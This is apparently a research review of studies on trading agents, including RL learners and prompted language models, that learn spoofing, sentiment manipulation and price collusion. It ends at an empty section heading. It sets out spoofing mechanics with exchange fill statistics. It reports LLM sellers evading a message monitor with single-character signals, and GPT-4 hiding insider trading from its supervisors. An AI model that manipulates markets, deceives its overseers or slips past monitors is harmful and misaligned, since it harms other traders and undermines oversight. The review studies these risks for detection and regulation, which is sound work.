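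With only 500 executions, the model-based trader lost heavily at every level. The cost of trading grows with the square of the trade, so losses this large suggest wrong estimates led it to trade far too much. The RL agent avoided this by trading cautiously. The researchers repeated the model-based procedure 100 times but report no comparable repetition for the RL agent, so its advantage might vary between training runs.

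The agent's strategy was to buy for 20 periods and then sell everything in the last one. Much of this came from the design. The reward function, as the researchers write it, rewards the agent for buying, and the rules force it to end with no holdings. When the researchers reversed the sign of the price term, the agent sold first. The agent mainly had to learn how much to trade. The researchers' formulas imply that twenty equal purchases followed by one sale are profitable only if each purchase is smaller than about 0.14 units, and that the best possible profit from this pattern is about 0.0005. The agent earned that amount, so it seems to have learned a suitable size, though it missed the more profitable option of selling over several periods.

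In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) let a small neural network decide when to buy and sell. They trained it with an evolutionary search in a market of 20,000 investors who follow recent price moves. Over 2,000 simulated days, it went through 8 to 11 cycles of buying, pushing up the price and selling, for an average return of 37.7%. Price impact in this market grows with the square root of the order's size. If an order for one share moves the price by one unit, 100 separate one-share purchases raise it by 100 units, but a single sale of 100 shares lowers it by only 10.

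In a simplified version of their equations, the sustained cycles disappeared when price impact was proportional to order size. They survived when the other investors stopped following price moves, so this kind of manipulation depends on how impact varies with order size and does not require trend-following investors. This result applies only to sustained cycles, and the program could still profit with too little capital to sustain one.

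A trader with a stake outside the market may not need its trades to be profitable. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studies a trader that benefits from moving a benchmark, a published figure calculated from market prices. The trader learned some of its strategies through deep RL, which uses neural networks in place of a table. It did worse in the market but gained more from the benchmark. If a developer includes that outside stake in the reward, a check for suspicious trading profits could miss the manipulation.

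### Learning needs a market that reacts

A program can discover manipulation only if its actions affect prices during training. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most profitable candidates and recombines them. Each candidate was a list of 800 instructions to buy one share, sell one share or wait. After 15 million simulated markets, the best list was to buy heavily at the start, then sell to trend followers after they had pushed the price up.

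When Mizuta replayed fixed prices that did not respond to the program's trades, the best list simply bought while the stock was cheap. Every candidate faced the same random events, and Mizuta ran the whole search only once, so the winning list was tailored to one market. The experiment shows that such a search can find manipulation, but not how often it would.

A trader can also provoke the reaction with words. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let an RL trader set the tone of social media posts written by a small language model. Another trader bought or sold according to the mood of its feed. The RL trader's only goal was its reward, and it had no information about what the tone setting meant. Its average daily profit rose from about $533 to $803 when its posts entered the feed, which Byrd takes as evidence that it learned to manipulate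 the other trader.

But that trader lost only about 2.50 dollars more per day, so nearly all of the gain must have come from elsewhere. Daily profits for a single stock typically varied by 1,500 dollars or more, and two of the nine stocks became less profitable. The experiment makes manipulation through posts plausible, but it does not establish how much of the extra profit came from manipulation.

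## Which order books reward spoofing, and does thin trading make it worse?

Byrd's learner profited from misleading bids because ten traders in its market relied on the order book to predict prices. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas looked for the same reaction to the order book in Nasdaq data and worked out when a market maker's best strategy includes spoofing.

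### Order imbalance and how traders react to it

Order imbalance compares the quantities waiting at the two best prices:

imbalance = (best bid quantity − best ask quantity) ÷ (best bid quantity + best ask quantity)

The imbalance lies between −1 and 1. Cartea and colleagues call a book buy-heavy if the imbalance is above 1/3, which means the quantity at the best bid is more than twice that at the best ask. They call the book sell-heavy if the imbalance is below −1/3, and neutral in between.

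It takes little money to tilt a thin book. The invented book in the first section has 60 contracts at the best bid and 50 at the best ask, so its imbalance is 0.09. Another $16.40 of bids, for 41 contracts at 40 cents, would make it buy-heavy. Kalshi's sample book has 75,000 contracts bid for and 5,010 on offer, so someone would have to offer about 32,500 more just to make it neutral.

Other traders act on an imbalance between buy and sell orders in the book. A market order to sell trades immediately at the best bid. In April 2023, such orders for Apple shares arrived at a rate of 0.179 per second when the book was neutral and 0.606 per second when it was sell-heavy. If orders arrive independently of one another, the chance of at least one within t seconds is 1 − e^(−rate × t), which over five seconds is about 59% for the neutral book and 95% for the sell-heavy one.

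An arriving sell order may not fill a new bid for Apple, because the bid joins a queue that averages 583 shares. The sell orders that arrive in a sell-heavy book are also smaller, averaging 64 shares against 103 in a neutral one. Cartea and colleagues estimated the chance of a fill by adding a hypothetical one-share order to the back of the recorded queue. An Apple bid filled within five seconds 52% of the time in a neutral book and 62% in a sell-heavy one. A spoofer who wants to buy Apple displays a large ask to gain those ten percentage points.

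The gain varies a good deal between the six stocks in the study:

| Stock | Average shares at best bid | Bid trades within 5 seconds, neutral book | Same, sell-heavy book | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 3,378 | 13% | 21% | 62% |
| Cisco | 2,088 | 10% | 19% | 79% |
| Apple | 583 | 52% | 62% | 19% |
| Amazon | 532 | 46% | 56% | 22% |
| Tesla | 190 | 62% | 67% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 114 | 57% | 61% | 6% |

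The tilt made the least difference where the queues were shortest. This is only weak evidence against the idea that thin books are the easiest to exploit, because all six stocks trade constantly and Microsoft's share volume was higher than Cisco's.

A bigger problem is that most of these imbalances arose for ordinary reasons, so the figures may overstate the effect of a fake one. Pulido, Rosenbaum and Sfendourakis (2023), in *Understanding the worst-kept secret of high-frequency trading*, model a market maker who knows where the price is heading and whose best strategy is to post quantities that predict the move. In such a market, sellers may arrive when the book is sell-heavy because they have the same news as the market maker, not because they have seen the book. But at least some traders do read it. Cartea and colleagues cite a survey by the Dutch markets regulator that found imbalance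 to be a key input to trading algorithms.

Traders may also look beyond the best prices. The model in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) suggests that spoof orders are more likely to be placed some distance from the best price. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) uses the size of new orders and their distance from the best price to predict price moves on cryptocurrency exchanges.

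### When the best strategy includes spoofing

The market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model observes its own holdings and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. In each period it can place a small or large order at the best bid or best ask, trade one unit immediately, or do nothing. Unfilled orders expire before the next period, and at most one unit of a large order can trade. As in Byrd's market, the spoofing-like pattern is a sequence of orders. A maker that already holds stock places a large bid, and in the next period it places an ask.

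The maker's reward each period is its change in wealth minus α × (units held)², where α measures aversion to inventory risk. A bid or ask that trades earns half the spread, while an immediate trade costs half the spread.

Cartea and colleagues prove that for some values of α the best strategy includes the sequence if three things are true:

1. An ask is most likely to trade in a buy-heavy book and least likely in a sell-heavy one, and the reverse holds for a bid.
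2. In a buy-heavy book an ask is more likely to trade than a bid, and in a sell-heavy book a bid is more likely to trade than an ask.
3. A large order reliably tilts the book in the next period.

The proof covers makers that hold stock in a sell-heavy book and makers that are short in a buy-heavy one. In a neutral book, it covers at least one of these two types of maker. For Apple, over five seconds, an ask trades 44% of the time in a sell-heavy book, 48% in a neutral one and 58% in a buy-heavy one. The figures for a bid are 62%, 52% and 47%, so the first two conditions hold. They also held for the other five stocks, and at intervals of one second and half a second, except that two of Tesla's figures were practically tied.

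The sequence pays because an ask is more likely to trade once the book turns buy-heavy. For example, a maker holding two units in a sell-heavy Apple book places a large bid, which has a 62% chance of buying a third unit. The book then turns buy-heavy, which raises the chance of an ask trading from 44% to 58%. The chance of buying and reselling a unit within ten seconds therefore rises from 27% to 36%, and each completed round trip earns the spread, about 1.17 cents a share.

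In this case the maker wants its large bid to trade. Cartea and colleagues call this the round-trip motive and contrast it with the more familiar motive of returning to a preferred inventory, which an accidental purchase sets back. The inventory motive can be weak in a busy stock such as Apple, where the large bid is more likely to buy a unit than the following ask is to sell one. In the example they plot for Amazon at five-second intervals, spoofing was optimal only when the maker gained from a fill. Both motives occurred for Cisco, probably because a large bid there trades only about 19% of the time.

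García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, a later version of the work, uses "spoofing" only for cases where the maker would rather the large order did not trade. This is closer to the legal definition, which depends on intent. Makers with and without this preference can place identical orders, so a regulator could not tell them apart from the order record alone.

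### Inventory risk and the spread

A market maker that tolerates more inventory risk spoofs more often, because an accidental fill adds a smaller penalty. Holding three units instead of two raises the penalty from 4α to 9α per period, where α measures the maker's aversion to inventory risk. If α is 0.0001 dollars, the increase is 0.05 cents per period, which is small next to the half-spread of about 0.58 cents on an Apple share. If α is 0.001 dollars, the increase is 0.5 cents in every period until the maker sells the unit. Above a certain α, spoofing is never optimal.

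A narrower spread also discourages spoofing. Every term in the reward is proportional to either the spread or α, so halving the spread halves the range of α for which spoofing is best, as long as the chances of a fill stay the same. At a spread of zero, the range disappears, because a maker that wants to sell can do so immediately at no cost and gains nothing by waiting for a better price. Thin markets usually have wide spreads, so in this respect they favour spoofing.

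A large order must tilt the book more reliably in some stocks than in others. For most of the six, García Arenas finds that the order can fail between 20% and 50% of the time without breaking the third condition. For Cisco and Intel, where a tilt helps most, the limit is between 4% and 20%, so a spoofer must succeed at least 80% of the time. The pattern also held in simulations with a trend in the asset's value, a choice of three price levels, or two units of the large order trading at once.

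### What "will learn to spoof" assumes

Cartea and colleagues conclude that a learning algorithm will spoof in all six stocks for some range of α. They compute the best strategy from the estimated probabilities and assume that the algorithm finds it, but many learners in the pricing and trading experiments in earlier sections settled on something worse. Real market makers may also fall outside that range of α.

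The third condition is also an assumption about other traders. The large order has expired by the time the maker places its ask, so the tilt lasts only if others have added orders on the same side. Cartea and colleagues infer that traders do this because more bids than asks arrive when the book is buy-heavy. The inference has the same weakness as the fill estimates, since the bidders may be responding to news.

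The other traders in the model never learn to distrust large orders, and nobody fines the maker. In Cartea's (2020) earlier model, an investor who deliberately spoofs weighs the extra revenue against the expected fine, and spoofs less as the fine grows. A learning program would respond the same way only if its developer included the fine in the reward or the program was fined during training.

### Two market makers that learn together

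Cartea and colleagues then put two market makers in the same simulated book. If they place large orders on opposite sides, the orders cancel out, but if only one places a large order, both can trade on the resulting imbalance. The first maker is more cautious (α = 0.0001) than the second (α = 0.00001).

The table shows the average number of spoofing sequences per 50 periods for Cisco, at one-second intervals. It compares two makers that had each worked out a strategy as if alone with two that went on learning together by Q-learning.

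| Starting inventory | Prepared separately: cautious / tolerant maker | Learned together: cautious / tolerant maker |
|---|---|---|
| Both zero | 37.1 / 37.1 | 20.1 / 36.5 |
| Both hold four units | 14.7 / 12.6 | 0.0 / 13.0 |
| Cautious holds four, tolerant is short four | 21.3 / 18.5 | 0.0 / 10.8 |

When the makers started with inventory, the cautious one stopped spoofing and traded on the tilts that the tolerant one created. The tolerant maker bore the risk of accidental fills, which hurts it less. In the last row, large orders that cancelled each other out fell from 4.6% of the total to none. But for Amazon, conflicting orders in the same situation rose from almost none to 2.3%.

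Cartea and colleagues also report that two makers starting from zero learn to exploit each other's sequences and so spoof more than they would alone. Their figures for a lone maker are doubtful, because they give both 13.7 and 11.6 sequences for the same case, the cautious maker starting with four units of Cisco. The columns are probably out of order. Rearranged to fit the other results, the figures imply that the two makers would produce about 69 sequences if each traded alone, more than the 57 they produce after learning together.

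The evidence that agents learn to divide the labour is therefore better than the evidence that learning together increases spoofing. The cautious maker benefits from leaving the risk to its rival and needs no threat to do so, so the division of labour is not evidence of enforcement. It could still make spoofing harder to detect, because a monitor that looks for one account placing both the misleading order and the profitable one would miss a pair of bots that each place one of them.

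### Making a simulated market less liquid

*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of how liquidity affects spoofing. Its market has one market maker, one spoofer and 24 other traders. Twelve of these 24 ignore the order book. The other twelve use recent orders to estimate how likely each price is to attract a trade, then choose the price with the highest expected gain.

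The spoofer misleads this second group with a bid for 200 units, one tick (the smallest price step) below the best bid. The traders count waiting bids as partly rejected. If a trader has recorded four successes and one failure at some lower price, it estimates an 80% success rate there. A bid for 200 units that has waited 50 time steps counts as 20 more failures, which cuts the estimate to 16%. The trader concludes that low bids are unlikely to succeed and bids higher. Meanwhile, the spoofer offers one unit for sale at a higher price.

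Gu and colleagues varied liquidity through the market maker's quotes. They changed the distance between its best bid and best ask, and the gap between its further orders on each side. For each of the nine combinations they searched for the spoofer's most profitable asking price. The table gives that price in ticks above the asset's estimated value:

| Gap between the maker's further orders | Best quotes 16 ticks apart | 64 ticks apart | 256 ticks apart |
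|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ticks | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 50 ticks | 40 | 80 | 110 |
| 100 ticks | 100 | 110 | 140 |

In the most liquid market, the maker's own asks start only 8 ticks above the asset's value, so a spoofer who asks for much more sells nothing. Misled traders who see these asks are also more confident that a modest bid can succeed. In the least liquid market, the maker's asks start 128 ticks above value, and the spoofer does best by asking for 140 above, fourteen times its markup in the most liquid market. It makes fewer sales at that price, but Gu and colleagues report that its total profit was substantially higher in illiquid markets.

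The spoofer trained by RL showed the same pattern. It was trained with proximal policy optimisation on 2,500 simulated markets and chose its asking price from information such as the time left, the imbalance and recent price moves. The misleading bid was built in, so this experiment, unlike Byrd's, measures how well a spoofer can exploit a market and does not test whether a learner would discover spoofing there.

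The traders who read the order book lost the most in illiquid markets, while those who ignored it gained in every setting because they could sell to the misled traders at higher prices. A third, cruder spoofer always asked for one tick above the estimated value. It sold so cheaply that the traders who read the book generally gained, except in the least liquid markets, where the higher prices they paid cancelled the benefit.

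Updating orders faster helped spoofers less in illiquid markets. A spoofer that updated its orders every 50 time steps earned 34.5% more than one that updated about every 167 steps in the most liquid market, but only 12.6% more in the least liquid. The slower spoofer still made more accidental purchases, especially in illiquid markets, where fewer genuine bids stood ahead of its large spoof bid.

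### Evidence that points the other way

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, they found that liquidity favours spoofing because trades go through faster. The Martínez-Miranda model, in which a trader moves through a grid of portfolio values, measures how easily a manipulator can complete its own trades. It has no market maker to undercut the manipulator or steady other traders' expectations, which are the two ways liquidity protects the market in Gu and colleagues' simulations.

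Findings from real exchanges also conflict. Lee, Eom and Park used Korea Exchange records that identify individual traders and, according to Cartea and colleagues, found that spoofing was very profitable and tended to target volatile, low-priced shares in smaller and less transparent companies. Yun-Yi Wang, by contrast, found that spoofing in Taiwanese index futures was associated with high trading volume, high volatility and high prices.

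Both studies record where or when people chose to spoof, and that choice depends on the risk of detection and the number of potential victims as well as the profit from each attempt. The Korean result fits the idea that thin trading helps spoofers, but small companies also differ from large ones in how much investors know about them. In the Taiwanese data, spoofing may be partly a cause of the higher volume associated with it, since Wang also found that spoofing increased volume and volatility. Wang also reported wider spreads, but a Canadian study that García Arenas reviews found no strong sign of them.

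Much of the disagreement comes from using "thin trading" to mean both wide, sparse quotes and few active traders. Gu and colleagues made the market maker's quotes wider and sparser but kept the same 24 traders, who arrived just as often and half of whom read the order book. Their result is good evidence that wide quotes make spoofing more profitable when there are still traders to mislead, but it does not cover markets where hardly anyone is trading.

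A spoofer could have fewer victims in a market with fewer traders. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), whose simulator Gu and colleagues built on, let traders choose whether to use information from the order book. Fewer traders used it when a spoofer was present, but some still did because the book remained informative. In a market with only a handful of traders, there may be nobody using that information at any given moment.

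Even if some traders do read the order book, they may take a long time to react. Suppose sell orders for a contract arrive once an hour, and a sell-heavy book raises that rate by the same factor as for Apple, about 3.4. A spoofer who displays a large ask for five minutes then raises the chance of at least one sell order from 8% to 25%. That chance reaches 95% in five seconds for Apple, but here the spoofer would have to leave the ask in place for about 53 minutes, while anyone with good news about the event could buy from it.

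## Do language-model agents collude or spoof when they are only prompted?

Unlike a Q-learner, a prompted agent doesn't keep a table of estimates that bad luck can distort, and it doesn't go through millions of trials in which it could learn a punishment strategy. Researchers have studied prompted agents mostly as sellers, so there is much more evidence on collusion than on spoofing.

### Two sellers and two prompts

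Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods. It also saw a short file of plans and another of insights, both of which it had written in the previous period. It knew its own cost but not the demand formula, and nobody told it that its competitor was a program.

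All the agents had instructions to put long-run profit first. The profit prompt repeated that goal and included a warning against undermining profitability. The sales prompt added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level. Agents with the profit prompt earned close to the monopoly profit and sometimes charged more than the monopoly price. Agents with the sales prompt charged 1.69 on average, a price index of 0.48. Agents with either prompt correctly answered a separate question about whether a lower price sells more, so the sales prompt gave them no new information.

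Telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones left the average price at 1.69, although impatient sellers should find it harder to keep prices high. When one seller had the profit prompt and the other had the sales prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the sales prompt charged less than the other and earned more.

Prompt wording also affected agents acting as buyers. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed bids up to its full value. Each agent earned 11.5% of the item's value per auction when the prompt stressed that low bids raise profits, but only 0.6% when it stressed that high bids win more auctions. Two bidders would each earn 11.5% if both bid about 77% of the item's value.

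In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79 (0.70 on the price index), but the average profit was 0.43 on the profit index. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, the profit index would have been about 0.89. Prices must therefore have varied widely between runs or between the two sellers, so the average price overstates how well they coordinated.

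### Do the agents punish a price cut?

Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let the agent choose its price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038.

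These effects are small, about a twelfth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The researchers also erased the agent's insights each time, which may have had its own effect. But the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, so the content of the plan seems to matter.

To assess whether an agent would retaliate against a rival's price cut, Fish and colleagues estimated how closely its price follows the rival's previous price. With the profit prompt, a cut of 0.10 by the rival lowered the agent's next price by about 0.01, and by about 0.02 in the long run if the rival kept its price low. They consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. However, a seller that considers only its current profit would lower its price by 0.03 to 0.04 after the same cut. The agents reacted less than that, at least to the ordinary price changes in the data.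 Tran and Yu's audit found that some of the behavior cited as evidence of punishment also appears in agents that look only one period ahead.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found that reactions to undercutting became less frequent over time in markets with four sellers. In the first 30 periods, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek agents cut their own price after more than half of new undercuts. After that, the Gemini and Claude agents did so about one time in five.

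In some of these markets, prices stayed high because no agent tried a different price. All Gemini agents opened at a price of 3.00, and in 4 of 20 Gemini-only runs they stayed there. The monopoly price with four sellers is 2.05, so each earned about 0.034 per period, less than half the competitive profit. According to the demand formula, any one of them could have earned about 0.54 by cutting its price to 1.80. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium from which no firm had an incentive to deviate.

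### What happens with more sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of sellers from two to five. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open reasoning model, and were told to discount future profits by 5% per period. Each market ran ten times, and each run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

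They report that the price premium rose from 22% with two sellers to 36% with three, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. But they measure every premium against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers the competitive price is lower, so these figures understate the premium. The table recalculates it from the demand formula:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Reported premium | Recalculated premium |
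|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, though they could have settled on it just because it is a round number. Four sellers charged about the same premium as two. The figure for five is still too low, because their prices never settled and Keppo and colleagues report only the lowest final price in each run.

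More sellers made coordination slower. Two sellers took 195 periods on average to settle, and four took 542. The price index fell from 0.73 with two sellers to 0.42 with four and 0.26 with five. These results support the view that larger groups coordinate less well, but they do not show that five sellers compete fully.

### Why differences between agents can break coordination

Differences between sellers can remove the enforcement that makes undercutting unprofitable. Keppo and colleagues calculate how patient a seller must be if rivals detect a cut with probability ρ and then charge the competitive price for ever:

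minimum discount factor = (D − C) ÷ [ (D − C) + ρ × (C − N) ]

Here C is the profit when both sellers keep the high price, D is the profit from undercutting and N is the competitive profit. In the two-price game described earlier, these are 0.338, 0.368 and 0.223. If the rival always notices a cut, a seller needs a discount factor of at least 0.21 to keep the high price. If the rival notices one cut in ten, the minimum rises to 0.72, and if it never notices, no discount factor is high enough.

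When one agent could see its rival's past prices and the other could not, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. In the run of this experiment that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent without price data stayed at about 1.60, and the other tested higher prices, got no response and settled at 1.55.

The missing price data does not fully explain this, because the uninformed agent could have used its own sales to detect a price cut but did not. Demand was fixed, so if its sales fell while its own price stayed the same, the rival must have cut its price. A cut by the rival from 1.60 to 1.55 would have reduced the uninformed agent's sales by 9%.

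Unequal patience had a similar effect. Two agents that considered only current profit charged the competitive price, while one such agent and a patient agent charged 1.62 on average. The patient agent would have gained little by charging more, because its rival had no reason to raise its price too.

Pairs of a language model and a Q-learner never settled in 1,000 periods. The lowest final price averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 when it went on learning. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to the language model holding its price steady as a signal that the Q-learner could not interpret. There are simpler explanations. The Q-learner had trained with a different partner, and Calvano and colleagues' programs also lost most of their coordination when their rivals changed. Under the stated exploration rule, the Q-learner would also have made only about 250 random choices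 in training, compared with about 250,000 in Calvano and colleagues' main setting. A comparison with two Q-learners that had trained separately would show whether the type of algorithm matters.

A difference in model size hardly affected the price. When the 32-billion-parameter model competed with a 14-billion-parameter version, they settled at 1.78 but took more than twice as long. In the run described in detail, the larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually moved towards it.

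Lee tested mixtures more widely, using the cheapest current model from each of four companies. The profit index below is negative if sellers earn less than the competitive profit, which can happen because they charge too much:

| Four sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
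| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The choice of model made more difference than whether the sellers were alike. Across all runs, the average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Mixing Gemini and Claude seems to have helped the sellers by correcting Gemini's excessive prices. Claude agents opened at 2.50 instead of 3.00, and only one of the 20 mixed runs ended far above the monopoly price. The market with one seller of each kind had nearly competitive profits, but its difference from the single-model average is no longer statistically significant after Lee's correction for testing seven mixtures.

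In mixed markets, Gemini agents usually settled at the highest price and earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek agents that priced just below them. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, the seller with the sales prompt also charged less and earned more. A firm that noticed this would have a reason to switch to a model or prompt that charges slightly less.

Mixing different agents does not reliably make other kinds of market more stable either. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, from the same starting conditions, simulated asset markets with several models sometimes stayed near the asset's value and sometimes produced bubbles.

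### When lower prices do not mean less collusion

Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests with GPT-5-mini, running each market five times. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, far above the monopoly price. The average fell to 2.09 when the agents had unequal information and 2.00 when they had unequal patience, which the researchers read as weaker collusion. But by the demand formula, two sellers earn about 0.24 each at 2.31 and about 0.33 each at 2.00, so the differences between agents helped customers and probably the sellers too.

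Two GPT-5-mini agents that were supposed to maximise current profit charged about 1.05. At that price each earned about 0.02 per period, a tenth of the competitive profit, so they failed at their task. Patient agents that the researchers had told to avoid collusion charged about the same, and few firms would keep an instruction that nearly eliminates their profit.

Forbidding collusion in the prompt may not work everywhere. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors in which GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents chose quantities instead of prices. In that experiment, the prohibition did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

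### Sellers who can send messages

In the pricing experiments, a formula simulates the customers. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues used language models as both buyers and sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025). Five buyers and five sellers traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller 80 dollars and was worth 100 dollars to a buyer. In each round, every agent could offer to trade one lot. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices.

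The agents saw recent bids, asks and trades. They added one memory per round to a permanent list and could rewrite a note on strategy. In the standard version, each seller could also send a message to all the other sellers once per round. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 agents. The number of trades is a rough estimate from the profits and prices, out of a possible 150:

| Conditions for sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, roughly |
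|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 | 80 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | 45 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 | 365 | 60 |
| Messages and urgency | 96.26 | 378 | 25 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | 96.16 | 450 | 30 |

When sellers could exchange messages, they asked for higher prices and their asks moved closer together. Another language model also scored their written reasoning as more coordinated. But buyers could refuse to pay, and the sellers seem to have sold far fewer lots. Their average profit was lower, though the uncertainty ranges with and without messages overlap for both price and profit.

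Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would let all ten agents trade. A price above $90 could therefore result from either collusion or tougher bargaining.

To create urgency, the researchers added a message from a fictional chief executive that threatened to decommission agents without healthy profit margins and said agents would be scored on the average price of their completed trades. Prices rose sharply, but a seller could follow that message by holding out for 96 dollars without coordinating with anyone.

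The researchers added oversight by warning sellers that they would lose their licence if they colluded and by having another agent read their messages. If that agent detected strong collusion, sellers could send no more than five characters at a time. Trade prices fell, but some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single characters, such as a downward arrow that could mean a lower price. When sellers also received the urgent message, oversight made almost no difference to the price.

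The choice of model had a smaller effect. GPT-4.1 sellers traded at 91.44 on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at 88.63 and a mixed group at 89.37, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The mixed group had the highest average profit, but that difference is uncertain too.

### Spoofing and other market abuse

Spoofing was nearly impossible in the double auction because no agent could display an order for more than one lot. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordinary trading tasks in a simulated order book. The models triggered alerts for trading with themselves, but none for spoofing. Such tasks give an agent little reason to mislead anyone, so a model under strong pressure to make money might behave differently.

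Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of a different kind of market abuse by a prompted model. In a simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024), GPT-4 traded on inside information and hid this from its supervisors, more often when it was under greater pressure. This makes it plausible that a model would break a trading rule to earn more. It is weaker evidence that a model would spoof, because spoofing also requires a well-timed sequence of orders and other traders who react to them.

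Some tests cannot show whether spoofing is profitable. ReguSim (2026) examines whether language-model traders follow financial rules, but Nandi and colleagues note that its prices do not depend on the agents' orders. A misleading order therefore could not move the price.

Testing whether a model will abuse a market requires watching it trade, because its answers about its own behavior can be wrong. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, and it said no. But their GPT-4 pricing agents had kept prices above the competitive level.

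### How the models compare with the strongest ones

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are several generations old, and the DeepSeek model that Keppo and colleagues used was small even for 2025. GPT-5.2 was a leading model when Fish and colleagues tested it but no longer is. Lee used models on sale in September 2026, but only the cheapest, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are more recent but also rank below the best.

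The results do not show whether stronger models collude more. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2 earned a smaller share of the available monopoly profit than GPT-4, while GPT-5-mini charged much more than the DeepSeek model. Saxena and colleagues found that advanced models adapted to the other traders and could profit from less capable ones, sometimes making prices more volatile. This suggests that a stronger model would be more likely to find that it could earn far more by undercutting rivals stuck at a price of 3.00, but it might also be better at predicting when a rival would retaliate.

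## What does reinforcement learning teach language-model agents about their rivals?

Prompted agents often charged high prices without punishing rivals that undercut them. Training on profits might change that, because retaliation can be profitable if it makes a rival back down. Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices and to trade, then tested whether anything enforced the profits the models reached.

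### Testing a copy of the market

Tran and Yu copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes. In the copy, they force one agent to deviate for a single period, for example by cutting its price by 10%. Both markets then continue with the same random events and the same random numbers for sampling the models' answers, so later differences between them should come from the deviation. When they copied a market without forcing a deviation, the two versions gave identical answers 94–98% of the time for models they ran on their own machines, but only 23–45% of the time for models reached through OpenAI's service, which makes the OpenAI results noisier.

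They also ran placebos, agents that could not collude because they traded alone or considered only current profit. If a placebo reaches the same prices as the real agents, high prices alone are not evidence of strategy.

Another check is to multiply every price and cost by ten. This doesn't change the incentives, so an equilibrium has the same score on the collusion index. If the score changes, the agents are following a rule about particular numbers.

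Finally, the audit has to detect agents that are known to punish. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to respond to a rival's price cut by charging the competitive price for a period. The model lowered its price by 1.72 times the rival's cut, and the rival's cut lost money. Traders with similar instructions responded clearly to deviations when they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total order flow, noise kept triggering their punishments, and their response to a real deviation was too small to distinguish from zero. A finding of no punishment is therefore less informative when orders are hidden.

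### What each training partner taught

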